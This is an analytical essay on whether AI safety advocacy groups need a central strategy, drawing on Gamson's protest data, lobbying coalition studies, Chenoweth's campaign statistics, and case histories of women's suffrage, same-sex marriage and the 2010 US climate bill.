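The groups might concentrate without a leader if they can see which bill already has more support. But the 40 units behind the licensing bill then have to join the 60 behind the liability bill, and each side would prefer the other to move. If the licensing bill's supporters would gain something from liability, they have a reason to give way eventually, though perhaps after the legislative session has ended. If they think the liability bill is worse than no law, they have no reason to join, and counting 100 units for the movement is misleading because up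 to 40 of them would be used against the liability bill.

An organisation that collects everyone's contributions and directs them might solve the problem, but it can also make things worse. *Delegation and coordination with multiple threshold public goods* (Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani, 2020) reports experiments in which people could contribute to several projects, each of which succeeded only if it received enough. Some could give through an intermediary instead of directly. The intermediary led to more successful projects and higher earnings only when it was formally committed to supporting projects that benefited the group. Without that commitment, people contributed less and fewer projects succeeded. This suggests that the terms of a strategy owner's mandate matter as much as having a strategy owner, although the laboratory participants were not choosing between rival laws.

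### Many judges, one campaign

A bill can fit several of these models at once. It needs a threshold of support to pass, so the groups should act together. But whoever chooses the bill may be wrong about its value, and a united movement will then put all its effort into the mistake. Separate groups also hold the knowledge about what legislators would accept, and they may exaggerate what they know.

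The groups can reduce this conflict by separating the decision from the action. Suppose five organisations with independent judgement vote on whether to support a bill, and then all act on the result. With the error rates used earlier, they would back a harmful bill 3% of the time and a good one 97% of the time, and they would put all 100 units of pressure behind any bill they backed. A single owner would bring the same pressure but choose wrongly 16% of the time. Five groups acting freely would rarely miss a good bill, but they could easily divide their pressure between two good bills.

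This requires the losing groups to support, or at least not attack, a bill that they voted against. They could promise that more easily for one bill than for everything the movement does. All the groups could also agree in advance that a group that won't accept the result doesn't get a vote.

The same procedure would be harmful in research. If all five groups honestly compare plan A with plan B, they will all vote for A, the better plan. The whole budget then goes to A, and the chance of success falls from 44% to 40%.

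## Statistical studies of movements and lobbying coalitions

The models above use invented success rates. Estimating real ones means drawing a fair sample of groups, finding out how each was organised and deciding whether it won. The sociologist William Gamson did this in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which is still the best-known statistical evidence that centralised groups do better.

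### Gamson's 53 groups

Gamson studied what he called challenging groups, which try to mobilise people who are not yet politically organised and to change the behaviour of someone outside the group, such as an employer or a government. He picked 53 at random from the hundreds active in the United States between 1800 and 1945. They included many trade unions and some revolutionary groups.

He then coded how each group was organised. A group was bureaucratic if it had a written constitution or charter, a list of members and at least three levels, such as national officers, branch heads and ordinary members. It was centralised if a single leader or committee held the real power, even if its constitution placed that power elsewhere. He also recorded whether the group had split into factions.

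Gamson measured success in two ways. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate spokesman for the people it claimed to represent. It won new advantages if those people got what the group was asking for, during the campaign or soon afterward. A group could win one without the other. An employer might raise wages but refuse to deal with the union, which Gamson called preemption. Or the employer might give the union's leaders a seat on a committee and change nothing else, which he called co-optation.

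*What Works?* (Fuller, 2005), a review of research on nonviolent action, reports that 49% of Gamson's 53 groups won most or all of the new advantages they sought. *What explains the success or failure of particular social movements?* (2024), a student essay that cites a page of Gamson's book for its figures, reports that groups won new advantages 75% of the time if they were both centralised and bureaucratic, and 15% of the time if they were neither. The four combinations of structure average about 13 groups each, so 15% may mean only two successes. But even if these two combinations had only a dozen groups each, luck alone would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time.

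Groups that split also did worse. Gamson thought bureaucracy helped because it kept a group ready to act, and central power helped because it stopped quarrels from splitting the group.

### Goldstone's challenge

Gamson mostly compared one feature at a time with the outcome, so he couldn't tell which features would still matter after allowing for the others. He published his full dataset, and other sociologists soon reanalysed it. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, analysed many features at once. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, lists the five that they found most closely related to success, in order of importance: not trying to displace the opponent, having many allies, avoiding factional splits, having specific and limited goals, and being willing to use sanctions. Centralisation and bureaucracy are not on the list, though they may have helped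 indirectly by preventing splits. If so, a group that stayed united in some other way would presumably have done as well.

Mirowsky and Ross asked in 1981 whether a group's success depended mainly on the group itself, third parties or the situation. They concluded that the group's own features mattered most, particularly its beliefs and goals, but also its organisation.

Jack Goldstone had rejected this whole approach a year earlier. He objected to how Gamson chose cases and coded their outcomes, and when he reanalysed the data he found that neither organisation nor tactics affected success. He proposed a model in which a group has a fixed chance of succeeding in any year, whatever its structure. *What explains the success or failure of particular social movements?* reports that he found successes clustered in periods of social upheaval, and that the yearly chance of success almost exactly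 matched the yearly chance of upheaval. On this view, a group succeeds mostly because it still exists when a crisis comes.

Organisation could still matter by helping groups last longer. Suppose every group has a 5% chance of winning each year. A group that lasts 20 years has a 64% chance of winning at some point, while one that lasts five years has a 23% chance. If a treasurer and a membership list help a group survive, well-organised groups will win more often overall, even if structure doesn't improve their chances in any given year. Gamson and Goldstone could then both be partly right. For AI safety, this would favour keeping several organisations going, with draft bills ready, until an accident makes legislators want to pass one. That takes stable funding and patience, but not a single leader.

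Gamson replied to Goldstone in 1980, as did Foley and Steedly, and Goldstone answered them. Giugni describes the exchange as mostly about method, but it also reflected a wider disagreement between sociologists who explain protest by the resources groups control and those who explain it by political opportunities.

In 1992 Frey and colleagues returned to the question with three versions of the data: Gamson's original, one with changes Goldstone had suggested, and one with their own changes. They found that groups did better at winning new advantages if they avoided splits and did not try to displace their opponents. Their analysis took Goldstone's objections into account, which is reassuring. They also accepted part of his argument and wanted a model that included both a group's strategy and the constraints it faced.

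### What counts as winning

Coding decisions can create some of these patterns. Gamson found that groups with a single demand did better than groups with several. But if success means winning most of what a group asked for, having several demands makes success harder almost by definition. Suppose each demand has an independent 40% chance of being met. A group with one demand then has a 40% chance of success, while a group with five demands has a 32% chance of winning at least three. But the group with five demands has a 92% chance of winning at least one, so it would be far ahead if any gain counted as success.

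The groups' aims create a bigger problem. American groups that wanted to replace the government failed however they were organised. In a made-up example where structure makes no difference, 80% of groups with modest aims succeed, but only 5% of groups that want to displace their opponents do. If 16 of 20 centralised groups have modest aims and only four of 20 loose groups do, 65% of the centralised groups will succeed and 20% of the loose ones will. A gap nearly as wide as Gamson's could therefore appear without structure causing any of it. The later analyses deserve more weight than the 75% and the 15% because they considered aims and structure together.

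It also makes campaigns within AI safety hard to compare. A ban on superintelligence would require the leading companies to give up what they were founded to build, while a testing requirement would delay them somewhat and cost them some money. A campaign for the ban would probably fail more often than one for the testing requirement, even with identical leadership.

*The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, describes a movement that any coding scheme would struggle to classify as a success or a failure. The Townsend Movement, which started in 1934, wanted the government to pay $200 a month to Americans aged 60 or older, funded by a sales tax. It never got this, but it influenced the Social Security Act of 1935, which provided for the elderly in a different way. Whether that counts as a success depends on how strict the coder is. Somebody who codes PauseAI in 2040 may face the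 same problem if there is a licensing law but there has been no pause, and will also have to guess how much PauseAI contributed to the law.

### Did the structure come first?

Success can make a group more structured. Once an employer recognises a union, for example, the union needs negotiators, a treasurer and a reliable list of members. Suppose 20 of 40 loose groups win, for reasons unrelated to how they are organised, and then 12 of the winners centralise but only four of the losers do. A researcher who studies them afterwards will find that 75% of the centralised groups won, compared with 33% of the loose ones. To rule out this explanation, the researcher would need to know how each group was organised before anyone knew the result. This is a serious worry for Gamson's sample because it includes so many unions.

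The data also leave out some groups. *Movement Emergence and Success* criticises researchers for relying on case studies of major movements, which amounts to choosing cases by their outcome. Gamson's random sample was a large improvement, but he could sample only groups that had left some trace. Failed groups that kept minutes and membership lists are easier to find than those that kept no records. If the missing groups are mostly loosely organised ones that failed, the data make loose organisation look more successful than it was, and the true gap should be wider than the one Gamson found.

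Historians write more about winners, which creates a bias in the other direction too. A coder is more likely to find evidence that a winner had a constitution or an executive committee, and may record a poorly documented loser as having neither when it had both. The success rates alone can't show which bias was larger.

### A centralised organisation is not a centralised movement

Even if Gamson was right, his figures describe single organisations. Ten AI safety groups could each have a constitution, a membership list and a powerful director, and so count as centralised and bureaucratic, while the movement they formed had no leader. The 75% figure is therefore a reason for each group to organise itself this way, but it is little evidence about whether anyone should run all ten.

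The finding about splits doesn't apply to a disagreement between PauseAI and Redwood Research. They have never been one organisation, so their disagreement isn't a factional split in Gamson's sense. It would become one if they both joined a central body with a single strategy. Fuller thinks splits do harm mostly because factions compete for resources and spend more time fighting each other than fighting their opponents. Separate groups do some of this too, but they don't have to fight over who controls a shared organisation.

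Zelditch, an early critic of Gamson's method, pointed out that one group's success may depend on the fate of other groups in the sample. A disciplined lobbying organisation might get its bill because an unruly campaign had alarmed legislators, and a researcher using Gamson's method would attribute the success to discipline. Fuller describes evidence for a similar pattern, known as the radical flank effect. Officials may prefer to negotiate with moderates once radicals appear, and outside donors may give the moderates more money.

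Fuller concludes that whole movements benefit from a variety of ideologies and tactics. In the American women's movement, for example, one branch formed the National Organization for Women and another formed consciousness-raising groups, so different kinds of women could find a place in the movement. She contrasts this with activists' frequent calls for more unity. But she acknowledges that researchers have studied this question less systematically. Her examples also come largely from movements that achieved a lot, so they have the same selection problem as other famous cases.

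The evidence for unity is no better. Faunalytics' *What Makes A Successful Protest Movement?*, a summary of a review of protest research, lists a clear, consistent message or a united front among the factors with only limited evidence. Gerlach (1971) suspected that people judge movements with a bias towards hierarchy, assuming that a pyramid with a chain of command is efficient and mature and that a movement of many independent segments is disorganised, even when those segments often act in the same way.

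Steedly and Foley's result about allies seems more relevant to AI safety than their result about centralisation, because it concerns relations between separate organisations. The two results may be connected. Staggenborg's 1988 study of the abortion rights movement found that groups with more developed structures could spare people to work with coalition partners, while looser groups struggled to. If that holds elsewhere, such groups would make it easier for a movement to do without a common leader.

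### When coalitions get what they want

Studies of lobbying coalitions look at such alliances directly. They can often measure success more precisely than Gamson could, because researchers can compare a regulation's draft with its final version. *Policy Influence*, for example, takes a random sample of American federal rules and codes by hand whether each coalition got the outcome it sought.

In 2012 Nelson and Yackee linked coalition lobbying to changes in federal rules. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied a later stage, when the president's Office of Management and Budget reviews regulations before they take effect. They expected lobbying to work best when the groups agreed with each other. Across more than 1,500 regulations, a rule was more likely to change during the review if groups had lobbied on it. This was also true when only business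 groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. A united coalition of AI safety charities might therefore achieve little without support from some companies.

*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examines comments co-signed by several organisations on nearly 350 federal rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that included different kinds of organisation, but not those of coalitions that were merely bipartisan or were dominated by business interests.

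Having varied members doesn't always help a coalition, though. In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) analysed 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and measured how far each attained its policy preferences. Coalitions with more varied members did significantly better on issues that many advocates were lobbying on, but worse on issues that attracted little lobbying. Junk's explanation is that policymakers worry more about broad support when an issue is prominent, and that outside pressure gives unlikely allies a reason to overcome their differences. On a less prominent issue, the allies still face the difficulty of working together but have less to gain. Junk's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so a group can't use it to judge how large a concession an extra ally is worth.

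These studies have a selection problem of their own, because groups choose when to cooperate. *Lobbying makes (strange) bedfellows*, which examined 72 European Commission policies, considered groups' need for influence as one reason for joining a coalition. If weak groups are the ones that join, a simple comparison will make coalitions look less useful than they are. It will overstate their usefulness if groups unite mainly behind demands that are likely to succeed anyway. Broad agreement may also just mean that no one strongly objected to the change.

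Taken at face value, Junk's results support the alliances that some AI safety organisations have made with labour unions and child-safety groups over federal AI bills, which are now among the most heavily lobbied issues in Washington. They also suggest that two or three specialist groups might do better without such allies on an obscure technical standard for model evaluations. Junk (2019), in *Success through cooperation*, also found that cooperation mainly benefits advocates with fewer resources, so small policy groups have more reason to join coalitions than large ones. None of this requires someone permanently in charge of strategy, because a coalition can form around one issue and its members can oppose each other on the next.

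### Leaderless protest and its falling success rate

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth has data on much larger campaigns that tried to overthrow a government or win independence. Between 1900 and 2006, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded, according to a summary in the online magazine Waging Nonviolence. In 2020 Chenoweth reported that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had reached about 65% in the 1990s but had dropped below 34% since 2010.

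Chenoweth thought leaderless organisation was part of the reason. People can now use social media to gather a large crowd within days, without first building an organisation that could plan the next step, negotiate with the government or keep participants to an agreement. Earlier campaigns took longer to assemble but had more organisation to rely on after the protests ended.

But campaigns changed in other ways over the same period. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. Chenoweth also blamed a greater tolerance of violent fringes and an overreliance on street demonstrations, which are easy to improvise but may put less pressure on a government than strikes. The effects of these changes are hard to separate from those of leaderlessness, because quick organising on social media could encourage leaderlessness and all the other changes.

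Another possibility is that governments have become better at surviving. Chenoweth doubted this for lack of evidence, but the record of violent campaigns seems to support it. About 8% of them have succeeded since 2010, less than a third of the rate for 1900 to 2006. Armed groups usually have commanders, so a lack of leaders probably didn't cause this decline. The weakest governments may also have fallen by the end of the 1990s, leaving later campaigns with tougher opponents on average.

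These rates can't be used to forecast AI safety campaigners' chances, because the campaigners want laws from mostly elected governments, not new governments. Chenoweth also describes a slightly different weakness from the one people complain about in AI safety. A crowd that met online last week has nobody who can negotiate or plan for next year. AI safety has dozens of organisations with directors, budgets and staff who can do both, and the complaint is that nobody can do so on behalf of them all.

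## Three campaigns with a central strategy: votes for women, same-sex marriage and the 2010 US climate bill

Three American campaigns each had a written strategy and a recognisable group in charge of it, so they can show how leaders get a plan accepted and what they do about people who won't follow it, which a success rate can't. Suffragists won the vote for women in 1920, gay rights groups won same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, and environmentalists failed to get a climate bill through the Senate in 2010. All three are famous partly because of how they ended, so nobody can use them to estimate how often central strategies work.

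### Carrie Chapman Catt's Winning Plan

In 1915 the largest group campaigning for women's votes was the National American Woman Suffrage Association (NAWSA), a federation of state branches. Its members disagreed badly about strategy, according to the Catt Center's *Carrie Chapman Catt*. Some wanted to keep winning the vote state by state, usually through referendums in which only men could vote. Others wanted a federal constitutional amendment, which would cover every state at once. That December Carrie Chapman Catt, who had led the association from 1900 to 1904, reluctantly became its president again.

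In June 1916 NAWSA asked both main parties to endorse votes for women without specifying the method. Both did, but they left the question to the states, which Senator Henry Cabot Lodge had demanded as a condition of any Republican endorsement. Catt's board responded by holding the association's annual convention early, in September. The board thought the movement was in crisis, but it didn't want to dictate a policy without consulting workers from every state.

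Six months of work in Washington had produced an honest count of votes in Congress, which showed that the amendment couldn't pass. In a closed session, Catt asked the state leaders for a "solemn compact" signed by at least 36 state branches, because three-quarters of the 48 states had to ratify an amendment. Each branch would promise to win over its state's members of Congress and a majority of its legislature. More than 36 signed, according to Infoplease's *Women's Suffrage*.

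The branches had different jobs. According to the Library of Congress' *Shall Not Be Denied*, NAWSA planned to avoid campaigns in states it considered hopeless, mostly in the South, and pay for more promising ones, while lobbying Congress and preparing for ratification. Some branches would ask for partial rights, such as a vote in presidential elections. Southern branches sought a vote in party primaries, which women in Texas won in 1918, according to the Massachusetts Secretary of State. Catt couldn't ignore the South altogether, because 13 states were enough to block an amendment and 11 had belonged to the Confederacy.

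Catt had a clear mandate within NAWSA, but she still prepared carefully before presenting her plan to its convention. The encyclopedia entry *Catt, Carrie Chapman* reports that she kept the plan secret until then so that more militant members couldn't criticise it in advance. The delegates spent an afternoon debating whether to work for a federal amendment, for state laws or for both, and voted for both. Catt (1916) then argued in *The Crisis*, her address to the convention, that the federal amendment should be the ultimate aim and that work in the states should prepare for it. She called women who had dropped state work because they were counting on the amendment "more dangerous enemies of our cause than the known opponent".

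She also controlled money, because the magazine publisher Miriam Leslie had left more than $1 million to her personally in 1914. This made Catt less dependent on the branches' contributions. She presumably would not have given much to a branch that wanted help with a hopeless referendum.

Infoplease's account describes "a great army in perfect discipline" after the compact, with no defections or even doubts. The text appears to come from a history that Catt co-wrote, so it may overstate how obedient her followers were. The compact also covered little beyond the campaign for the vote, which may be one reason it held. After the council of the National American Woman Suffrage Association offered the government its members' services if the United States entered the First World War, some pacifists objected. Early in 1917, Catt wrote to the state presidents on the association's behalf, assuring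 them that nobody could make this work compulsory for any state or local branch.

### The suffragists who refused

Catt's discipline didn't extend to Alice Paul. In December 1912 NAWSA had put Paul and Lucy Burns on its neglected Congressional Committee, which was supposed to lobby for a federal amendment. Both had worked with the militant suffragettes in Britain and, according to the *Historical Overview of the National Woman's Party*, wanted to bring some of that militancy to the American campaign. They organised a large procession in Washington in March 1913, and within a year their faction had left NAWSA. It became the Congressional Union, and in 1916 the National Woman's Party.

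Paul's group blamed the Democrats, who held the presidency and Congress, for the lack of an amendment. It therefore campaigned against every Democratic candidate in the western states where women could vote, including those who supported suffrage. At a convention in April 1916, recorded in Speaking While Female's *Forming the Woman’s Party* (1916), its leaders proposed organising a political party of women voters. NAWSA needed supporters in both parties and thought this approach was disastrous. Two women delegates to that year's Democratic convention refused to sign NAWSA's petition because Paul's campaign had made them suspicious of anyone who wanted a federal amendment. The National Park Service recounts that at one of the meetings held to settle the two organisations' differences, Catt pointed at Paul and said, "I will fight you to the last ditch!"

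Catt had no way to stop Paul, who had her own members and donors and didn't need NAWSA's permission to protest. The Woman's Party began picketing President Woodrow Wilson outside the White House in January 1917 and later burned his book and his effigy. Police arrested many of the pickets, and some went on hunger strike in prison. The House passed the amendment in January 1918 by 274 votes to 136, the minimum needed for a two-thirds majority. The Senate rejected it twice before passing it in June 1919, and Tennessee became the 36th state to ratify it in August 1920.

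People have disagreed ever since about which wing mattered more. The Woman's Party claimed that its campaign against the Democrats and its demonstrations had converted Wilson to the federal amendment. NAWSA believed that he had yielded to a movement that was growing despite the pickets. It dated his conversion to his speech at its convention in September 1916, when he told the women that he had come to fight with them. But he still favoured action by the states then, and he didn't publicly back the federal amendment until January 1918.

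Newspapers gave Catt most of the credit in 1920. According to the National Park Service, politicians who had changed their minds were quick to say that the troublemakers had not influenced them. But any who had given in to pickets would have had good reason to deny it. Paul's biographer J.D. Zahniser thinks the Woman's Party hastened the victory, although it had only tens of thousands of members while NAWSA had nearly a million.

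In the seven months before the House vote, police were arresting pickets, women were doing war work, and New York, which had 43 seats in the House, gave women the vote. Any of these could have moved Wilson or a few congressmen, and the timing doesn't show which did. The pickets may also have made Catt's lobbyists look more reasonable. Ratification is better evidence for her plan, because 36 legislatures approved the amendment in under 15 months. Paul's members lobbied some of them too, but NAWSA had spent years building organisations in nearly every state for this purpose. On balance, it seems that Catt's organisation was necessary and that Paul's made the issue harder to postpone.

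### A plan for same-sex marriage

The groups that campaigned for same-sex marriage never had a president like Catt, but in 2005 their leading lawyers and organisers agreed on a strategy paper. Massachusetts was then the only state where same-sex couples could marry, and voters in 13 states had banned same-sex marriage the year before. The paper sorted the 50 states by what each might realistically achieve. Ten would get marriage, 10 would get civil unions or something close to them, and 10 would get more limited recognition for couples. The remaining 20 would get laws against discrimination or, failing that, friendlier public opinion.

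The idea was that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court would impose same-sex marriage on a country where hardly any state had it. Once enough states did, a national decision would look less radical. Freedom to Marry, which the lawyer Evan Wolfson founded in 2003, turned this into its "Roadmap to Victory". The plan was to win more states, build a national majority in favour, and end the federal government's refusal to recognise same-sex couples married under state law. Several foundations pooled some of their grants through a fund called the Civil Marriage Collaborative, so that they weren't each choosing states separately.

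Nobody had elected these planners. They had influence because they employed most of the lawyers with experience of such cases, and could choose which couples to represent and in which states. They could only ask everyone else to wait. ACLU (2009), a joint advisory from the American Civil Liberties Union and its allies, urged couples not to sue the federal government, or their home states if the courts there weren't ready. The groups feared that early suits would produce bad rulings that would make the right to marry much harder to win and delay it for years. According to ABA Journal's *The National Pulse*, the movement's leaders had long agreed on this deliberate, state-by-state approach.

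### The lawsuit nobody could stop

Events in California tested the agreement. The state's supreme court allowed same-sex couples to marry in 2008, but that November voters passed Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage. On 26 May 2009 the court upheld Proposition 8 but left about 18,000 existing marriages valid. The next day a new organisation, the American Foundation for Equal Rights, announced that it was challenging the ban in federal court.

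Chad Griffin, a political consultant, ran the foundation's board. He had recruited two of the most famous lawyers in the country, Theodore Olson and David Boies, who had argued against each other in the case that decided the 2000 presidential election. Olson was a prominent conservative, and another conservative lawyer called his part in the suit a betrayal of everything he was supposed to stand for. The plaintiffs were Kristin Perry and Sandra Stier of Berkeley and Paul Katami and Jeffrey Zarrillo of Burbank, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rival lawyers team up to appeal same-sex marriage ban in federal court*.

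Griffin needed money to stay independent. The two lawyers worked part of the time for free and charged by the hour for the rest, which would cost millions. According to SCOTUSblog, the film director Rob Reiner persuaded wealthy friends to give $5 million to start the foundation. Many lawyers in the established groups worried that the foundation would compete with them for donations.

The announcement surprised many of those groups. Kate Kendell, who directed the National Center for Lesbian Rights, called it "a very high-stakes move", according to the Daily Journal's *Challenging Prop 8*. On the day of the announcement, nine national organisations issued their own advice, which The Washington Times (2009) reported as a split in the movement. They wanted to start in the states with the best odds and, in California, to go back to the voters. They thought the Supreme Court was probably not ready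 to rule in their favour, according to the ACLU's *LGBT Organizations Point Out that Lawsuits Could Set Back Progress on Marriage*.

Griffin's side had a serious reason not to wait. Salon's *An inspired match* (2015) reports that he and Olson expected other people to file federal suits soon, whatever the established groups advised. If the question was going to reach the Supreme Court anyway, they thought it would be better to have excellent lawyers and plenty of money behind the case. By April 2009 their team had studied the case thoroughly and concluded that it could win there. A strategy of waiting works only if everyone able to act waits, and anyone who expects others to act has a reason to go first.

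The established groups then asked to join the case they had opposed, but Griffin refused. In a letter that the Los Angeles Times (2009) obtained, he told the ACLU, Lambda Legal and the National Center for Lesbian Rights that they had "unrelentingly and unequivocally acted to undermine this case even before it was filed". He found it inconceivable that they would now fight hard to win it.

The groups had a substantial reason for wanting to join, though, because the judge, Vaughn Walker, had asked for evidence on several important questions and the lawyers already in the case preferred to rely on legal argument alone. According to Lambda Legal's *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, the groups asked to present evidence, on behalf of three community organisations, about the harm done by the marriage ban. The original lawyers and the city of San Francisco then offered to present equally full evidence themselves,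 and Walker turned the groups down. The groups helped to prepare for the trial behind the scenes, and in February 2010 three of them filed a brief in support of the case (Pizer, 2010, *Federal Prop 8 Trial Updates*). The movement's legal experts therefore contributed to the lawsuit even though they had lost control of it.

Walker ruled in August 2010 that Proposition 8 violated the federal Constitution. California's governor and attorney general refused to defend the measure, so its original sponsors appealed. In June 2013 the Supreme Court decided, by five votes to four, that the sponsors had no legal standing to appeal. That left Walker's ruling in force, and same-sex couples could marry again in California, where about one in eight Americans lived. The case didn't establish a right to marry in any other state.

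The right came by a different route. On the same day in 2013, the Supreme Court ruled for the widow Edith Windsor and struck down the law that stopped the federal government from recognising same-sex marriages. Federal judges cited that ruling as they overturned bans in one state after another. By June 2015, when the Supreme Court extended the right to the whole country in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, same-sex couples could already marry in 37 states. Mary Bonauto, one of the two lawyers who argued for the couples, had won the original Massachusetts case and belonged to one of the groups behind the 2005 plan.

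Griffin's lawsuit didn't produce the bad ruling that the established groups had feared. But it didn't prove them wrong about the Supreme Court, because the justices avoided the main question. They could do so only because California's officials had declined to appeal, which nobody could have counted on in May 2009. The case took four years to reach the Court, and in that time the number of states with same-sex marriage rose from a handful to 12, largely through the patient work that Griffin had found too slow.

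The lawsuit may not have been faster even in California. In November 2012, voters in Maine, Maryland and Washington approved same-sex marriage. If California's voters had done so on the same day, couples there could have married several months earlier than they did. But a new ballot campaign would have been expensive and might have lost. Jennifer Pizer of Lambda Legal acknowledged in September 2009 that a favourable court ruling could prevent any later ballot measure from taking the right away, but she still thought the answer lay in changing people's minds day by day (Lambda Legal, 2009).

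### The climate bill and the funders behind it

The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) was much more tightly organised. It united the heads of more than two dozen large companies with the leaders of a few big environmental organisations, including the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. They wanted a "cap and trade" law, under which the government would limit total carbon emissions and companies could buy and sell permits to emit. Members paid $100,000 a year and had to send their chief executives to long negotiations. They announced the partnership in January 2007 and published a detailed blueprint for the law two years later, just before Barack Obama became president.

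In *Naming the Problem*, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) traced the plan to an earlier success. In 1990 Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund had worked with an electricity executive and a Republican White House on a trading system to reduce acid rain. Emissions fell further than expected, and at a lower cost. Krupp and his allies hoped to repeat this with carbon. Their earlier bills had won 43 votes in the Senate in 2003, 38 in 2005 and 48 in 2008, and they thought a friendly president would bring them the rest of the votes they needed.

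The funders had also been looking for a single strategy. In August 2007 a group of environmental foundations published *Design to Win*, a report meant to guide donors through what it called a "dizzying array" of conflicting advice. *Design to Win* estimated that philanthropists were giving about $200 million a year to the most important climate work and asked for another $600 million. Several foundations then committed more than $1.1 billion over five years through a new body, ClimateWorks. The money paid for work in many countries, but a cap on American emissions was one of the main priorities. Large grants let the big environmental groups hire experts, lobby Congress and take part in USCAP's negotiations.

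USCAP had no authority over the rest of the environmental movement and didn't ask for any. It left the job of persuading the public to other organisations. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection spent $80 million to $100 million a year, much of it on advertising. Another group, Clean Energy Works, sent about 200 organisers to 28 states, but it only started after the House had voted. These groups said that climate action would bring better jobs and more security. They didn't discuss the details of the bill, which the insiders were still negotiating. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of Americans said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents called it "cap and tax" and claimed that it would cost a family up to $3,100 a year.

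In June 2009 the House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats against, many of them from states that depended on coal or oil. That summer, protesters from the new conservative Tea Party movement confronted Democratic members of Congress at public meetings. Republican senators who had seemed friendly backed away. John McCain, who had co-sponsored the first carbon bills, now faced a primary challenger from the right. In July 2010 the Democratic leader in the Senate, Harry Reid, gave up without a vote.

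### Was the strategy to blame?

Skocpol thought the plan relied on an outdated picture of American politics. She told a panel, described in Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), that USCAP had expected business to deliver the necessary Republican votes. But Republicans in Congress had been moving away from environmental laws since the early 1990s. On the League of Conservation Voters' 100-point scale for environmental votes, the gap between the parties grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010. By then, Republicans who compromised had more to fear from conservative primary voters than from business leaders.

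She also thought the bargain inside USCAP favoured the companies. A company could help to write a bill that suited it and still belong to a trade association that lobbied against the bill. Krupp's organisation couldn't do the same because it had staked its reputation on a deal with business, so it kept making concessions to save one.

Her main evidence was a comparison with health care reform, which became law in March 2010 under the same president and in the same economy. Its supporters included Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community groups. The coalition spent $47 million over two years, much less than the climate campaigners, and put its effort into networks of local organisations across the country. When a Republican won a Senate seat in Massachusetts in January 2010 and the health bill seemed finished, these local groups pressed Democrats to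 pass it, even though it no longer contained the public insurance plan they had campaigned for. The climate bill had no comparable network of local groups behind it.

Skocpol was comparing two central plans, so her preference for the one that reached beyond Washington doesn't count against central strategy as such. Health Care for America Now, the campaign she preferred, was quite centralised. It had a national steering committee, whose members had to assign two staff to the campaign and contribute at least half a million dollars in money or other resources. Every member group had to accept detailed principles, and the campaign planned to bind a lead organisation in each state by contract.

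Other people blamed circumstances. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* argued that the bill would have passed, and everyone would have praised USCAP's shrewdness, if the recession had come at another time or if the Senate had not had the filibuster, a rule that lets 41 of the 100 senators block most bills. Skocpol replied that the recession hadn't stopped the House from passing the climate bill or Congress from passing the health law. Others accused Obama of failing to lead, and she replied that the health reformers had made the same complaint about him and won.

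Her answer on the recession is weaker than it looks. Voters who were losing their jobs could see some use in guaranteed health insurance, while a higher electricity bill would have been one more worry. The filibuster is an even better objection. The health bill passed the Senate in December 2009 with the votes of all 60 members of the Democratic caucus and no Republicans. The climate bill could not have passed that way, because some Democrats from coal and oil states were expected to vote against it. More pressure from local groups might have changed a few of those votes, but probably not enough to reach 60.

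Even so, Grist seems too sure that the bill would have passed without the filibuster. About 17% of House Democrats voted against it. If the same share of the 59 Democratic senators in the spring of 2010 had done so, 49 would have voted for it, one short of a tie that the vice-president could break. One Republican vote would have been enough to make up the difference, and USCAP's whole strategy had been to find Republican supporters.

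Party polarisation is the hardest explanation to separate from Skocpol's own, because she agreed that it was decisive. She blamed USCAP for not noticing it, but she also admitted that the plan had not looked irrational before Obama took office. The funders' search for unity made the mistake more damaging. They made almost every large grant on the assumption that a bargain with business would produce a law, so when that assumption failed there was no second campaign to take over. Two alternative bills did appear in the Senate. One would have regulated only electricity companies, and the other would have taxed carbon and returned the money to citizens. Both came late, and neither had a national coalition behind it.

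Bill McKibben, who co-founded the climate group 350.org, raised a different objection in Grist's *Beyond baby steps*. He thought designing a bill that could pass was at most half the task. A partial health law still helps some patients, but in his view a small price on carbon would no longer do enough about global warming. If he was right, even a victory for USCAP might have achieved too little.

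The insiders drew other lessons. A few days after Reid gave up, Dan Lashof of the Natural Resources Defense Council blamed Republican obstruction and Obama, and suggested bringing more businesses into the negotiations. Skocpol noticed that most people who wrote such reviews concluded they had been right all along.

### Mandates, money and dissenters

| | Votes for women | Same-sex marriage | Climate bill |
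|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Catt was president of a membership organisation, and over 36 state branches signed her compact | The main groups agreed on a plan among themselves | USCAP's members made a bargain that bound only them |
| **Money** | Catt had a personal bequest of over $1 million, and Paul had separate donors | Foundations shared a plan, and Griffin found $5 million elsewhere | Most large foundations backed the same approach |
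| **Dissenters** | Paul left NAWSA and built a rival organisation | Griffin sued against the groups' advice | Critics could object freely but had little money for an alternative |

Catt had the strongest mandate. Unlike the other leaders, she could ask 36 branches to do different jobs on the same timetable and expect most of them to comply. But her mandate came from NAWSA's members, so it gave her no authority over Paul, who had left. Similarly, the 2005 marriage plan did not bind Griffin, who had never agreed to it. In both cases the leaders tried argument and public criticism, and neither worked.

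USCAP faced no rebellion on that scale, though the National Wildlife Federation left early in 2009. Its mandate was no better, but environmentalists who disliked the plan couldn't easily fund a national campaign of their own, whereas Paul and Griffin each had rich supporters who didn't depend on the established leaders. Control of money seems to have limited dissent more effectively than any vote or agreement did.

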